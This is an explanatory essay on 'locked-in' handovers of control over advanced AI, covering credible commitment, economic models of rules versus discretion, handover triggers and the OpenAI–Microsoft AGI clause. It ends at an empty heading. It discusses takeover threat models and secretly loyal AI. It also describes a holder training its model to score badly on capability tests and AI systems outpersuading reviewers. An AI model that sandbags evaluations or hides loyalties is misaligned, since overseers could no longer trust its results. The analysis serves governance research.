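# Locking in the wrong terms for a handover of power

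## What a locked-in handover is and why anyone would want one

A locked-in handover is an arrangement in which one body controls the most advanced artificial intelligence for a limited period, has promised to pass that control to others, and cannot easily change the terms of the promise. It combines two ideas that usually appear separately. Some researchers want a single project, national or international, to have a temporary monopoly on building the most capable AI. Others expect AI systems to become able to enforce agreements, even against the people who operate them. Combined, these would let a project hold a monopoly through the dangerous years and then have its own AI systems force it to give up control. Nobody has carried out such a handover, so any judgement of how one would go relies on analogies with constitutions, treaties, company contracts and self-executing software.

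In a handover of power, the holder is the body that has control now and has promised to give it up. The recipient is whoever is due to receive control, perhaps a group of governments or a new international body. The trigger is the date, test result or decision that starts the transfer. The handover terms set when control passes, to whom, in what shares and with what exceptions. Lock-in means making those terms so hard to change that they in effect bind people who take office later.

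### Why put one project in charge

Private companies are competing to build the leading AI systems, which gives each of them a reason to hurry and to skimp on safety. Competition also gives thieves more places to steal a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained system. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, cites RAND Corporation research which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing weights. She also cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of mental work. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses how to make such a project safer if a government sets one up, and takes no position on whether centralising is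 wise.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, tentatively favours a project overseen by a coalition of democracies, with at least a short-term monopoly. The main benefit of the monopoly is that a developer with no close rival could slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period of self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Forethought thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The developer could also ban the most dangerous uses and would find the weights easier to guard. To open up the lead, the project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. This would bring AGI nearer, which Forethought accepts in return for the ability to stop and start.

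The reason for making the monopoly temporary is that the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government without anyone having chosen that outcome, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). Somebody has to write the rules that the AI will follow, and somebody has to make the final decision where the rules are unclear or need to change. The obvious candidate is the project's governing board, which would then have ultimate control over its systems and over the systems they go on to build. If there were a large intelligence explosion, the project would soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, while nobody else did. That could give it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough for complete world domination. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army quickly and disarm every other one without bloodshed. It could still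 choose to hand power back, but nobody could force it to.

For this to happen, the builders must be able to make AI do what they intend. Progress must also be fast, last long enough to open a wide gap, and not depend much on outsiders. The outcome also depends on who owns the project. A private company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government has far more force and can step in. Other countries could hold back a single government by threatening war or withholding parts that chip factories need, but they would find it harder to hold back a coalition that included the whole chip supply chain. So a coalition, the design that best divides power inside the project, may also leave the fewest people outside who can resist it.

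It is unclear whether any lead would become decisive. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its rivals about powerful AI, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that the leader would have to reduce the expected harm from a retaliatory strike below a disastrous level, which requires meeting a set of demanding technical conditions. Forethought describes its own governance conclusions as weakly held and the note as work in progress, from a line of research it does not plan to continue. If the lead stays modest, a handover becomes a fairly ordinary negotiation among parties who can still hurt one another, and badly drafted terms do less damage.

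For the other case, Forethought wants the project to run under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after a set number of years. It argues that working out how to govern the world after AGI is very hard, and that people will do it better after more thought and with AGI to help them. Its draft treaty for such a project would require definitive arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that comes sooner.

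The precedent is Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, as described in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). In 1964 the United States signed quick interim agreements with its allies that gave it 60.1% of the votes and put an American company, COMSAT, in charge of running the system. In return, it committed to renegotiate. Talks opened in 1969, and the definitive agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself, with a transition that lasted until 1979. The dominant interim holder did give way, as it had promised. But the United States could not have run a world network alone, since other countries had to build ground stations or let American firms build them, whereas the holder in Forethought's world-government scenario no longer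 needs anybody's consent.

Intelsat's interim agreements also left the result open. The parties promised to negotiate, laid down some principles, and settled the new shares when the time came. A locked-in handover fixes recipients and shares at the outset, so the holder can't stall or dominate the talks. But it also prevents the parties from deciding later with better knowledge, which was the purpose of the interim period.

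### Why others would rather not start

Some critics reject the monopoly altogether, even a temporary one. Forethought has also published one of the clearest statements of this view. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares one Western project with several and finds the balance very unclear, but its best guess is that centralising is probably net bad. Rival projects have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's misconduct, so with a single project, fewer outsiders could detect it if someone trained the AI to be secretly loyal to a particular person. A single project would also be closer to the government, which leaves fewer independent centres of power. Its charter could include checks and balances, but these would be policies, which are easier to reverse than competition is to escape. The paper reports no convincing answer to the question of what, concretely,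 would stop such a project from ignoring its checks once it was hugely powerful.

The benefits also look smaller on this account. Regulation could moderate racing between Western companies, government could help several projects with security, and China would probably speed up in response to a merger. Forethought lists ways it could be wrong, and the most important is probably how it weighs the risks. Someone who thinks AI systems are quite likely to escape human control will accept more concentration of power in exchange for time. The note puts the chance of that catastrophe below 10%, which justifies less concentration.

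The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, objects that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population from ownership and influence, and that even Americans might have little say. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, as vice president, learned of it only after Roosevelt's death. Bostrom proposes that people and governments around the world buy shares in AGI companies, so that control rests on long-established property law rather than a new scheme. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* argues that the race itself could provoke conflict between great powers, make loss of control more likely and undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to protect.

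### Why the promise is hard to believe

Supporters can reply that the concentration of power will end, so much of their case depends on a promise. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that going back on it is impossible or costly. A commitment is credible when others believe the party will follow through. A handover promise is hard to make credible because the holder makes it while still weak and has to keep it after becoming powerful.

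When the agreement is signed, the future holder of power needs money, engineers and chips from other countries, and their agreement not to race it or attack its data centres. It offers to give up control later in exchange for this help now. In the interim it grows stronger and needs the others less. For example, a threat to stop selling it chips no longer works once its own systems can design and make them. By the time the handover is due, the holder has more to lose than ever by keeping its promise, and the others have fewer ways to punish it if it doesn't. The others can foresee this at the signing, so they trust the promise less and may stay out, race harder or strike early. This is a problem even for an honest holder, because the others can't tell it from a dishonest one making the same promise.

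Let G be what keeping control is worth to the holder, and P the worst penalty others can impose if it does. The promise to hand over power is self-enforcing only if P is greater than G on the due date. A wide margin at signing is weak evidence that this will be true, because G tends to rise and P to fall in the meantime.

Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They add a type shift problem, in which the people in charge change, or change their minds as domination comes within reach. They consider a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, which is easier to keep than a promise to hand over control because it only requires restraint. Even so, the usual ways of showing good faith work poorly in their analysis. Spending money up front reveals little, because an aggressive state gains even more from seeming harmless and will spend just as much. Public pledges depend on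 audiences who can punish a breach. Assets placed with a third party might work if the sum were large enough, but a sum that looks enormous now could be trivial to a country with powerful AI.

The outlook improves if others keep a threat of their own. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, model a contest between a technology leader and a laggard. They find that a pact can hold if the leader shares discoveries, because the laggard could resume racing if the leader cheated. A promise to pay later may not be credible on its own. When the rewards of winning are high, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small, and a successful monopoly would make it very large. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about realistic cases, because rivals who are unsure that a decisive lead is possible need less reassurance, and the assurance only has to last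 until the balance of power changes.

An AI enforcer might solve the problem by removing the holder's ability to cheat. A government needs soldiers, officials and engineers to help it break a promise, and in this scenario AI systems do most of that work. If the parties had trained those systems to refuse any order that violated the handover terms, and to transfer control when the trigger came, the holder's wishes on the due date would matter little. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility of "treaty bots" that verifiably enforce an agreement between two nations. Patell and Guest describe AI that would refuse its own operator and would help build only successors that refuse as well. They stress that nobody yet knows how to make refusals reliable or how a rival could check them, and that the same technique could lock in poorly chosen principles.

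### When the promise holds and the terms are bad

The parties have a reason to sign early, because an early agreement is more credible. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), which models bargaining between people and AI systems, concludes that a binding device between them is most likely to work if people set it up while they still have leverage, and that its terms will reflect the bargaining power of that moment. But early on, the parties also know least about the world in which the terms will operate. An enforcer that works perfectly will enforce any mistakes that result, along with what the parties intended.

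Locked-in terms can go out of date before the handover happens. Suppose a treaty divides control among nine governments according to their share of world chip production, and by the due date a new kind of hardware has made those shares meaningless. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* judges it more likely than not that, soon after AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress would happen within a decade. At that pace, a five-year interim period would bring half a century of progress. Forethought's own proposal has a smaller version of this problem. It would fix each country's voting weight so that no country could seize power by multiplying its population with artificial wombs or digital citizens, but Forethought concedes that fixed weights could become very disproportionate.

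Terms can also name recipients who are unready or have been captured, meaning that an interest they were supposed to be independent of now controls them. Suppose a new world assembly is due to take over on a fixed day, and by then the company running the project has put its own people in most of the assembly's senior posts.

The remaining fault is having no way to change the terms. Suppose every signatory comes to agree that the shares are unjust, but the AI systems carry out the transfer anyway because the treaty has no procedure for changing it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that parties could set up agreements to persist indefinitely even if both came to regret them. Without a way to amend the treaty, nobody can correct an outdated share or a captured recipient.

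In all of these cases, the holder gives up control exactly as agreed and the result is bad. Binding the holder more tightly makes this problem worse, although it is the remedy for a breach, in which the holder keeps control it should have given up. Anyone drafting terms has to guard against both problems, and they can be hard to tell apart on the due date. A holder that refuses to transfer power because the recipient has been captured will give the same explanation as one that simply wants to stay.

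## Deciding how firmly to bind

Anyone drafting handover terms has to choose how hard the terms will be to escape. Strict terms guard against a holder that won't leave, but loose terms make it easier to abandon a handover that everyone has come to regret. Economists have studied the same trade-off for decades in people who save too little, governments that borrow too much and central banks that let inflation rise. In each case, someone expects both to face a temptation and to learn something useful later. These models apply to a handover only by analogy. The biggest difference is that the holder would become harder to punish, unlike a government that overspends.

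### When the holder knows more but wants the wrong thing

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model a person who has to divide a fixed sum between spending now and saving for later. The person makes a plan beforehand, and values spending c and saving k at

θU(c) + W(k)

where U and W measure the benefit of each amount, and θ is how badly the person needs the money now. Nobody knows θ at the planning stage. By the time the person learns it, temptation has set in, and they choose as if the value were

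θU(c) + βW(k)

with β less than 1. The smaller β is, the more the person neglects the future. They can't change β, but while still planning they can remove some of their later options, for instance by locking savings away until retirement.

In a handover, the signatories correspond to the planner and the holder to the spender. The control the holder keeps is c, the control it passes on is k, and θ is the strength of the legitimate reasons for delay, such as a recipient that can't yet guard the weights. β measures how much the holder still cares about passing control on, compared with how much the signatories wanted it to.

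If β is 1, the holder shares the signatories' aims, and they should leave it free to act on what it learns. If they expect no news, they should fix everything in advance. When they expect both news and temptation, the answer depends on which is bigger. For the simplest case, with only a normal situation and an emergency, Amador and colleagues find that the terms should be identical in both if β is below the ratio of the normal θ to the emergency θ. If the honest reasons for delay are one and a half times as strong in an emergency, that ratio is two-thirds. A holder that gives passing on control less than two-thirds of its proper weight should then get no discretion, even though emergencies do happen and the holder can recognise them. When the temptation is a little weaker, the signatories should let the holder respond to an emergency, but the terms have to offer it more than they would ideally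 allow, or it would claim an emergency in normal times too.

When many situations are possible and their probabilities meet a certain condition, the best rule is a simple limit. For a saver this is a minimum level of saving, and for a government it is a cap on spending. For a handover, the equivalent would be a latest date, with the holder free to leave sooner. Holders with the strongest reasons for delay would all stay until that date. If the rule let them, they would stay longer than the signatories would want in any situation.

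Ambrus and Egorov (2013), in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected two results from the original paper. It had argued that when only two situations are possible, the best rule never involves "money burning", a penalty that destroys value without giving it to anybody. Ambrus and Egorov showed that it can, and that even with a continuous range of situations the penalty may fall on the person with the most urgent need. So a drafter shouldn't rule out letting the holder stay longer in an extreme emergency on condition that it destroys something it values, such as some of its own chips.

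The trade-off exists only because outsiders can't observe θ. If they could, the signatories would make the terms depend on it and the holder's temptation wouldn't matter. Drafters should therefore sort the possible reasons for delay into those an outsider could confirm and those that depend on the holder's word. The other assumptions fit a handover of power less well. In the model, an option that the planner removes stays removed, and the sum to divide doesn't grow, whereas the holder gains power throughout the interim period. The planner also knows how strong the temptation will be, but the signatories don't, and neither do the people who run the project, who have never had the chance to take this much power.

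### Letting the holder out at a price

A rule can also allow exceptions but penalize them. The standard example comes from monetary policy. A government that has promised low inflation is tempted to break its promise, because surprise inflation raises employment for a while. In 1985, Kenneth Rogoff proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low on average, but the banker does too little when a severe shock hits. Debelle and Fischer's *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?* describes Susanne Lohmann's 1992 refinement, in which the government can overrule the banker if it accepts a penalty. Knowing this, the banker gives way when a shock is big enough to make overruling worthwhile, and so responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

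For a handover, this would mean an enforcer stricter than the holder, plus an override that carries a serious penalty for the holder. Let G again be what keeping control is worth to the holder, and let E be the extra amount it would give up to avoid a disastrous handover. The penalty must be greater than G, so that the holder won't accept it merely to stay in power, and less than G + E, so that it will accept it to prevent a disaster. A government gains little from cheating in an ordinary year, so a suitable penalty is easy to find. But G might be enormous for a holder with a decisive advantage, and it tends to rise during the interim. If the signatories' uncertainty about G is wider than E, they can't choose a penalty that is sure to work.

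Exceptions also change what other people expect. Obstfeld's *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (1991) studies governments that fix their exchange rate but can devalue in a crisis if they accept a political penalty. In principle, a well-designed escape clause can do better than either a permanently fixed rate or complete freedom to change it. But if workers suspect a devaluation, they ask for higher wages to protect themselves. Firms then employ fewer people, and holding the rate becomes more painful, which gives the government more reason to devalue. The same clause with the same penalty could therefore lead to a good outcome or to one far worse than under a permanently fixed rate. A country could even suffer years of high unemployment without using the clause, which Obstfeld thought was probably a good description of Italy at the time.

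Something similar could happen while a holder is in charge. If rivals expect it to claim an exception, they may restart their own programmes or prepare an attack, and the holder would then have a real emergency to justify the exception. Obstfeld also finds that the penalty for using an escape clause must fall on the policymaker and not just on society, since a government that shares the penalty with everybody won't use the clause as society would want. A treaty that punished the holder by shutting down data centres that hospitals and banks depend on would have this weakness.

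### Having someone check the facts

Halac and Yared (2016), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification*, add an audit to this kind of model. A principal sets the rules for an agent who knows more than the principal but is biased towards spending more. The principal can pay for the audit, which reveals how much the agent needs. If the audit is cheap enough, the best arrangement is a spending limit with an escape clause. The agent spends freely up to the limit, and an agent with a much greater need can ask for an audit and receive the amount it justifies. An agent whose need is only slightly above the limit must stay within it, because an audit would cost more than the improvement is worth.

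Audits also constrain agents who never ask for one, because every large request brings an audit and so nobody can get a large allowance by exaggerating. That is partly why auditing everyone is never the best policy, however little it costs. If audits cost more, it may be better to check only middling requests, but then the principal must honour some allowances that the audit has shown to be too generous. Principals who can't hold themselves to that should use the plain limit with an escape clause whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. Signatories to a handover treaty would probably be in this position, since they would find it hard to stick to a decision they knew was bad about who controls the most powerful technology in the world.

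Halac and Yared also consider an agent with an extreme bias, who always wants the largest amount available. Such an agent should have no freedom without an audit. This case is the closest match to a holder that would keep control forever if it could, so the terms should give that holder no discretion and send every exception to a reviewer.

In the model, the audit always finds the truth, the agent can neither obstruct nor corrupt it, and the principal can punish a lie as heavily as necessary. These assumptions may not hold in a handover, where the holder may control the checker. Suppose the holder claims that the recipient's security is too weak to protect the weights. The reviewers might have to rely on tests designed by the holder's staff, run on its computers and interpreted by its AI systems, which may be better at persuading the reviewers than the reviewers are at spotting errors. Even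 if the reviewers caught a lie, they might have no effective penalty left. Halac and Yared conjecture that their results would survive small inaccuracies in the audit. But they expect a very inaccurate audit to be no better than money burning, because it would burden the agent without revealing anything.

A reviewer is most useful for checking claims about things the holder doesn't run, such as whether the recipient has held its elections or whether enough governments have ratified its charter. Claims about what the holder's own AI can do are the hardest to check, and a holder could most easily use them to justify staying in power.

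### When the holder can break the rule anyway

Every model so far assumes that a strict rule binds, but most real rules can be broken by someone willing to take the consequences. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement* (Halac and Yared, 2022) reports that 92 countries had rules limiting government borrowing, debt or spending in 2015, up from seven in 1990. It cites an International Monetary Fund finding that governments keep to these limits only about half the time. A breach can also outlast the crisis that caused it. After Chile's government broke its rule in 2009, the next administration continued to ignore it.

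In the model, society can punish the government only up to a point, and the punishment hurts society too. If the likely shocks meet a certain condition, the best rule is a limit with the heaviest available penalty for any breach, because milder penalties do harm without deterring enough. The weaker the heaviest penalty is, the looser the limit should be. If that penalty is weak and extreme shocks are rare, the best limit is one that the government would break in a severe crisis, accepting the punishment.

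This result is a reason to avoid strict terms that rely on ordinary penalties. The signatories' power to punish the holder is likely to shrink, so a limit that looks enforceable at signing may be far too tight to enforce by the due date. Stronger treaty language would not fix this. An AI enforcer might, if it removed the holder's ability to disobey, and the signatories could then set a tighter limit. But they would also lose a crude safeguard against bad rules, which is that the holder can break one and accept the penalty.

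### What the drafters can't list

The models also assume a known list of possible situations with a probability for each, which no drafter has. Economists use the term "incomplete contract" for an agreement that leaves out some situations that may arise. In a paper on persistent economic shocks, Halac and Yared observe that fiscal constitutions can't prescribe a policy for every contingency, and that leaving some discretion may therefore be best. A treaty on who will control superintelligence would have to cover many more contingencies, and its drafters would have no earlier example to copy.

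Some gaps arise because nobody foresaw a situation, and others because the drafters foresaw it but couldn't describe it precisely enough for an outsider to tell whether it had happened. Either kind can help the holder or hurt everyone. Suppose a treaty obliges the holder to transfer "all model weights", but by the due date most of its advantage lies in factories and robots that its AI has designed, which the treaty doesn't mention. The holder delivers the weights on time and remains the most powerful body in the world. Or suppose the treaty transfers control to a named council that has since merged with another organisation and no longer exists under that name. An enforcer that follows the text literally might find no recipient and transfer nothing.

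Longer terms can close some of these gaps but not all of them, and each extra provision is another thing to get wrong. If the treaty doesn't name someone to decide the cases it leaves open, whoever has control at the time will decide them, and that is the holder or its enforcer. Even a drafter who wants rigid terms therefore has to appoint someone to interpret them.

### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and arbitrary units. Enforcing a bad handover causes a loss of 60, and cancelling a good one causes a loss of 100. The terms turn out bad with probability 0.2. A holder that is free to choose always tries to cancel a bad handover, and tries to cancel a good one half the time because it wants to stay. The example compares a rule with no exceptions, complete freedom for the holder, and a reviewer who must approve any cancellation. The reviewer grants 90% of valid claims and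 10% of false ones.

| Rule | Loss when terms are bad | Loss when terms are good | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid | 0.2 × 60 = 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Free discretion | 0 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 100 = 40 | 40 |
| Reviewer | 0.2 × 0.1 × 60 = 1.2 | 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 4 | 5.2, plus the cost of review |

The reviewer is better than the rigid rule as long as review adds less than 6.8 to the expected loss. But this depends heavily on f, the share of false claims that the reviewer grants. Leaving aside what review adds, the expected loss is 1.2 + 40f, so the rigid rule, with a loss of 12, does better once f exceeds 0.27. The reviewer therefore has to be more than 3.3 times as likely to approve a valid claim as a false one. A reviewer who is controlled by the holder and approves everything brings the loss back to 40, the same as having no rule.

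The threshold depends on the other numbers. If the holder tried to cancel every good handover instead of half of them, the reviewer could grant only 13.5% of false claims before the rigid rule became better. A lenient reviewer may cause this change, since false claims are more tempting when they tend to succeed. If the terms were bad with probability 0.4, the rigid rule would lose 24, twice as much as before, and the reviewer could grant up to 72% of false claims and still do better. Fast technological change makes bad terms more likely because it makes terms go out of date.

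The harm assigned to a bad handover matters just as much. If it were 200 instead of 60, the rigid rule would lose 40, no better than letting the holder do as it liked. Someone who thinks that handing superintelligence to a captured recipient would be a permanent disaster should set this number very high. But someone who thinks the same about a holder that never leaves should also raise the number for that outcome, and the comparison may then come out much as it did before.

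The example omits how each arrangement would affect trust at signing. With the reviewer, the holder would cancel 22% of handovers, and about one in five of those cancellations would be dishonest. With free discretion it would cancel 60%, and two-thirds of those cancellations would be dishonest. Other countries might accept only the arrangement with the reviewer, or they might refuse both and start racing. If only a rigid promise would prevent a race, its loss of 12 may be worth accepting.

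### The case for allowing no exceptions

The best argument for full rigidity is that the party the terms are meant to restrain will use any exception. The holder chooses when to claim an exception and collects most of the evidence. It has years to prepare, with the best AI in the world to help. It may also be able to create the emergency that would justify the exception. A holder that is supposed to train the recipient's staff, for instance, could do the job badly and then point out that the staff aren't ready. And unlike a government that wants to borrow in a recession, the holder has as much reason to claim an exception in a quiet year as in a dangerous one.

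A rule without exceptions is also easier to police. If control hasn't passed by the due date, the holder has broken its promise, and nobody needs to judge its reasons. With an escape clause, other countries may spend months arguing about whether the holder's claim is valid while the holder stays in charge. An AI enforcer would have less to interpret, which would leave fewer openings for manipulation, but it would still have to decide whether a transfer had really taken place.

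Some evidence from government debt suggests that firm promises are valuable. Donaldson, Kremens and Piacentino's *Sovereign Bond Restructuring* used natural experiments to test whether investors benefit when a government commits not to renegotiate. A commitment on one class of bonds was valuable for that class and also, contrary to the standard theory, for others. Obstfeld's model also supports firm promises, since people who believe that a rate is permanent don't take the precautions that make it hard to maintain. Both concern promises that outsiders can price and that courts or markets can punish a government for breaking, so they are weak evidence about a promise by a body that might soon be beyond punishment.

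This argument is strongest when no reviewer could stay independent of the holder and the terms are unlikely to be bad. The first condition is quite plausible if one project has superintelligence. The second is much less plausible, because the drafters would be guessing about institutions and technologies that don't exist yet.

### The case for locking in as little as possible

The opposite argument is that the signatories know least on the day they sign, so every term they fix is a bet that they already know enough. A handover of superintelligence may also be impossible to undo, whereas a holder that keeps power for an extra year can still give it up afterwards, provided that something still binds it.

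Debelle and Fischer make a milder version of this point about central banks. Countries with more independent banks had lower inflation over the long run without slower growth, but Debelle and Fischer found that these countries also tended to lose more output in recessions. Germany's Bundesbank was one of the most independent and credible central banks, and its credibility should have reduced the output lost in lowering inflation. Yet between 1981 and 1986, Germany lost output worth about 21% of a year's GDP to cut inflation by six percentage points, while in a similar episode between 1980 and 1984, the United States lost about 16% to cut it by nearly nine. Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank can be too independent, and that it should have a clear mandate and be accountable for how it carries it out. A few recessions in rich countries can't settle this, but they do suggest that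 insulating an institution from temptation can also make it slow to respond to the harm it causes.

Much of the disagreement goes away if the drafters ask who gets the flexibility. The argument from temptation concerns the holder, so it supports binding the holder to leave, but not fixing how the recipients will share or use power. Neither the holder nor the first generation of signatories needs to settle that. Drafters could make the duty to leave very hard to escape, keep exceptions few and out of the holder's hands, and let the recipients decide most of the rest later, as the parties to Intelsat did with the final shares.

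Each recipient, however, will want a larger share, and a holder that wants to stay can encourage them to quarrel and then say that nobody is fit to take over. A duty to leave is therefore worth little unless the terms also specify what happens if the recipients can't agree, for example that control passes to a larger group in equal shares. Every party should find this fallback tolerable, but none should prefer it to the likely result of the talks, because a party that does has a reason to make the talks fail.

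## Choosing what starts the handover: a date, a test or a decision

A duty to leave means little until the terms settle when it begins. Drafters can choose a date, such as ten years after signing. They can choose a test, meaning a fact that an outsider could check, such as whether an AI system can do a given list of jobs. Or they can leave the decision to a person or body, such as a court, an expert panel or the signatories by vote. Most agreements mix these, since somebody has to judge whether a system has passed a test, and a date can start the handover if nobody ever decides.

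### Who can manipulate each kind, and how each goes out of date

A date is the hardest trigger to dispute, because everyone can check it. An AI enforcer would still need a clock that the holder can't tamper with, and the holder may run the computers that supply the time. The holder can't move the date, but it can prepare for it in ways such as leaving the recipient untrained or arranging a late crisis. The holder's opponents can keep quiet until it has left power.

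A fixed date can become outdated because drafters who choose, say, five years are guessing how fast AI will improve and how long the recipient will need to prepare. If AI improves faster than expected, the holder may be too powerful by the second year for anyone to enforce the handover. If it improves more slowly, the transfer may fall in the middle of the most dangerous work.

Whoever builds or runs the system being tested can manipulate the result in whichever direction benefits them. A holder of power that must step down once its AI reaches a certain level will want low scores. It could keep its best model away from the testers, or train the model to do badly on the chosen tasks. A company that benefits from passing will train its model for the test. A test also becomes outdated when it no longer measures what its drafters cared about. A list of tasks meant to detect a decisive advantage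 might prove easy for a system that gives no such advantage, or might leave out the abilities that do give one.

People who make a decision can take account of facts that no drafter foresaw, which neither a date nor a test can do. But whoever appoints them, pays them or supplies their information has influence over the result. This kind of trigger can also become unreliable over time, because successors may want different things, or the deciding body may keep its legal authority but lose the access or expertise it needs to judge.

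### The contract that waited for AGI

From 2019 until 2026, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its most important early investor, made some of Microsoft's rights depend on a test. Once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft's licence would not cover the new technology. The analogy with a handover of power is only partial, because nobody was due to hand over control of OpenAI and courts could enforce the contract. But the contract is probably the closest anyone has come to ending a powerful party's rights over AI when the AI reaches a certain level of capability.

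OpenAI first defined AGI in a statement of purpose, its April 2018 Charter, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". No one else was a party to this promise, so OpenAI could drop it without anyone else's agreement. The principles that OpenAI published in 2026 don't mention stepping aside, according to Euronews (2026).

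In July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told Fortune (2019) that the company had the option to license any given technology but no obligation to do so. The contract stayed private until it became an exhibit in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another founder, brought against OpenAI. The 36-page contract defines AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's Charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), so a phrase from a mission statement became a legal test.

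The phrase was a poor test. The Daily Star's *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* points out that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define, and that measuring a system's performance may be impossible before people use it in the real world. Laws or ethical worries might also slow that use, so a system could be capable of most work while doing little of it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the final say on whether the test was met, according to OpenAI's description of its structure, reported in CryptoSlate's *AGI is excluded from IP licenses with Microsoft*. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives had few reservations about any of this in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. A party that expects a trigger never to go off has little reason to argue over its wording, so drafters of a handover should worry if a future holder accepts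 one without argument.

OpenAI and Microsoft later agreed on a financial definition of AGI. Documents that OpenAI gave to investors said AGI would be achieved when its systems had the ability to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, including Microsoft, which came to about $100 billion. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, reproduces the wording from The Information's December 2024 report, and heise online's *General artificial intelligence* dates the agreement to 2023.

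Profit is easier to measure than "most economically valuable work", but it doesn't measure how capable a system is. A company could build a system that outperforms people at nearly everything and still make no profit because it spends all its income on data centres. Heise online says the clause was meant to keep Microsoft from misusing AGI, but $100 billion in profit doesn't mark the point at which misuse becomes dangerous. OpenAI was heading for a loss of around $5 billion in 2024 and expected no annual profit until 2029, so the trigger looked many years away however quickly the technology advanced. The test also referred to the "ability" to earn $100 billion, which nobody can observe before the money arrives, and several reports treated it as if OpenAI had to earn the money first. The trigger's effect was unclear too. According to The Decoder, one person told The Information that Microsoft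 would get any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI.

By 2025 the clause was causing trouble between the two companies. OpenAI alone could declare AGI, and Microsoft reportedly feared it would do so prematurely, based on one impressive model (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). OpenAI also needed Microsoft's support for a corporate restructuring, and the talks took nearly a year.

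The agreement that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October kept AGI as a trigger but changed who judged whether it had been reached and what happened then. An independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI sooner. Its rights to research, meaning OpenAI's confidential methods for developing models, would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. The revenue share between the companies would last until the panel verified AGI.

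The panel protected Microsoft against an early declaration of AGI but apparently protected nobody against a late one, because it could only verify a declaration OpenAI had already made. That suited a contract in which OpenAI gained from declaring early. But in a handover, a holder that must give up power when its AI reaches a certain level gains by never declaring that it has, and a panel that can only check declarations would wait indefinitely. The recipients, or the panel itself, would need the right to start an inquiry.

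On 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft jointly stated that the definition of AGI and the process for judging whether it had been reached were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms that replaced the AGI test, which had never been triggered, with fixed dates. Microsoft keeps a licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress".

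OpenAI and Microsoft appear to have changed their deal for commercial reasons, not because either changed its mind about AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate cause was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft thought might breach their contract. Axios' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins* (2026) adds that both companies wanted clearer financial terms and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors can price payments that stop in 2030 far more easily than payments that stop when a panel agrees that a machine outperforms humans.

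### What the freedom to renegotiate was worth

The two companies replaced a vague test with a measurable but irrelevant one, added a referee, reduced what the trigger did, and finally abolished it. They could do this because they were free to agree on changes. If in 2019 they had handed the clause to an AI enforcer that neither could overrule, the enforcer would have had to decide what "most economically valuable work" meant and then cut Microsoft off from technology that its customers relied on, perhaps when both companies thought its judgement was wrong. If they had locked in the profit test instead, the enforcer would not have acted on any system, however powerful, as long as OpenAI was losing money. Either way, the companies would have been stuck with a definition that both had come to dislike.

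But the companies were also free to discard a limit that existed partly for other people's benefit. Under its Charter, OpenAI's primary duty is to humanity, and the limit on Microsoft's rights was supposed to serve that duty. The public took no part in the negotiation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware reviewed the restructuring in 2025, and California's obtained promises about safety and charitable assets, but neither was a party to the contract. Similarly, the holder of power and the strongest signatory to a handover treaty might agree to drop an inconvenient trigger, and the weaker recipients, who needed it most, might find out only afterwards. Renegotiation is therefore a safeguard only if the people protected by the trigger can refuse the change.

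### A date that held: the Philippines

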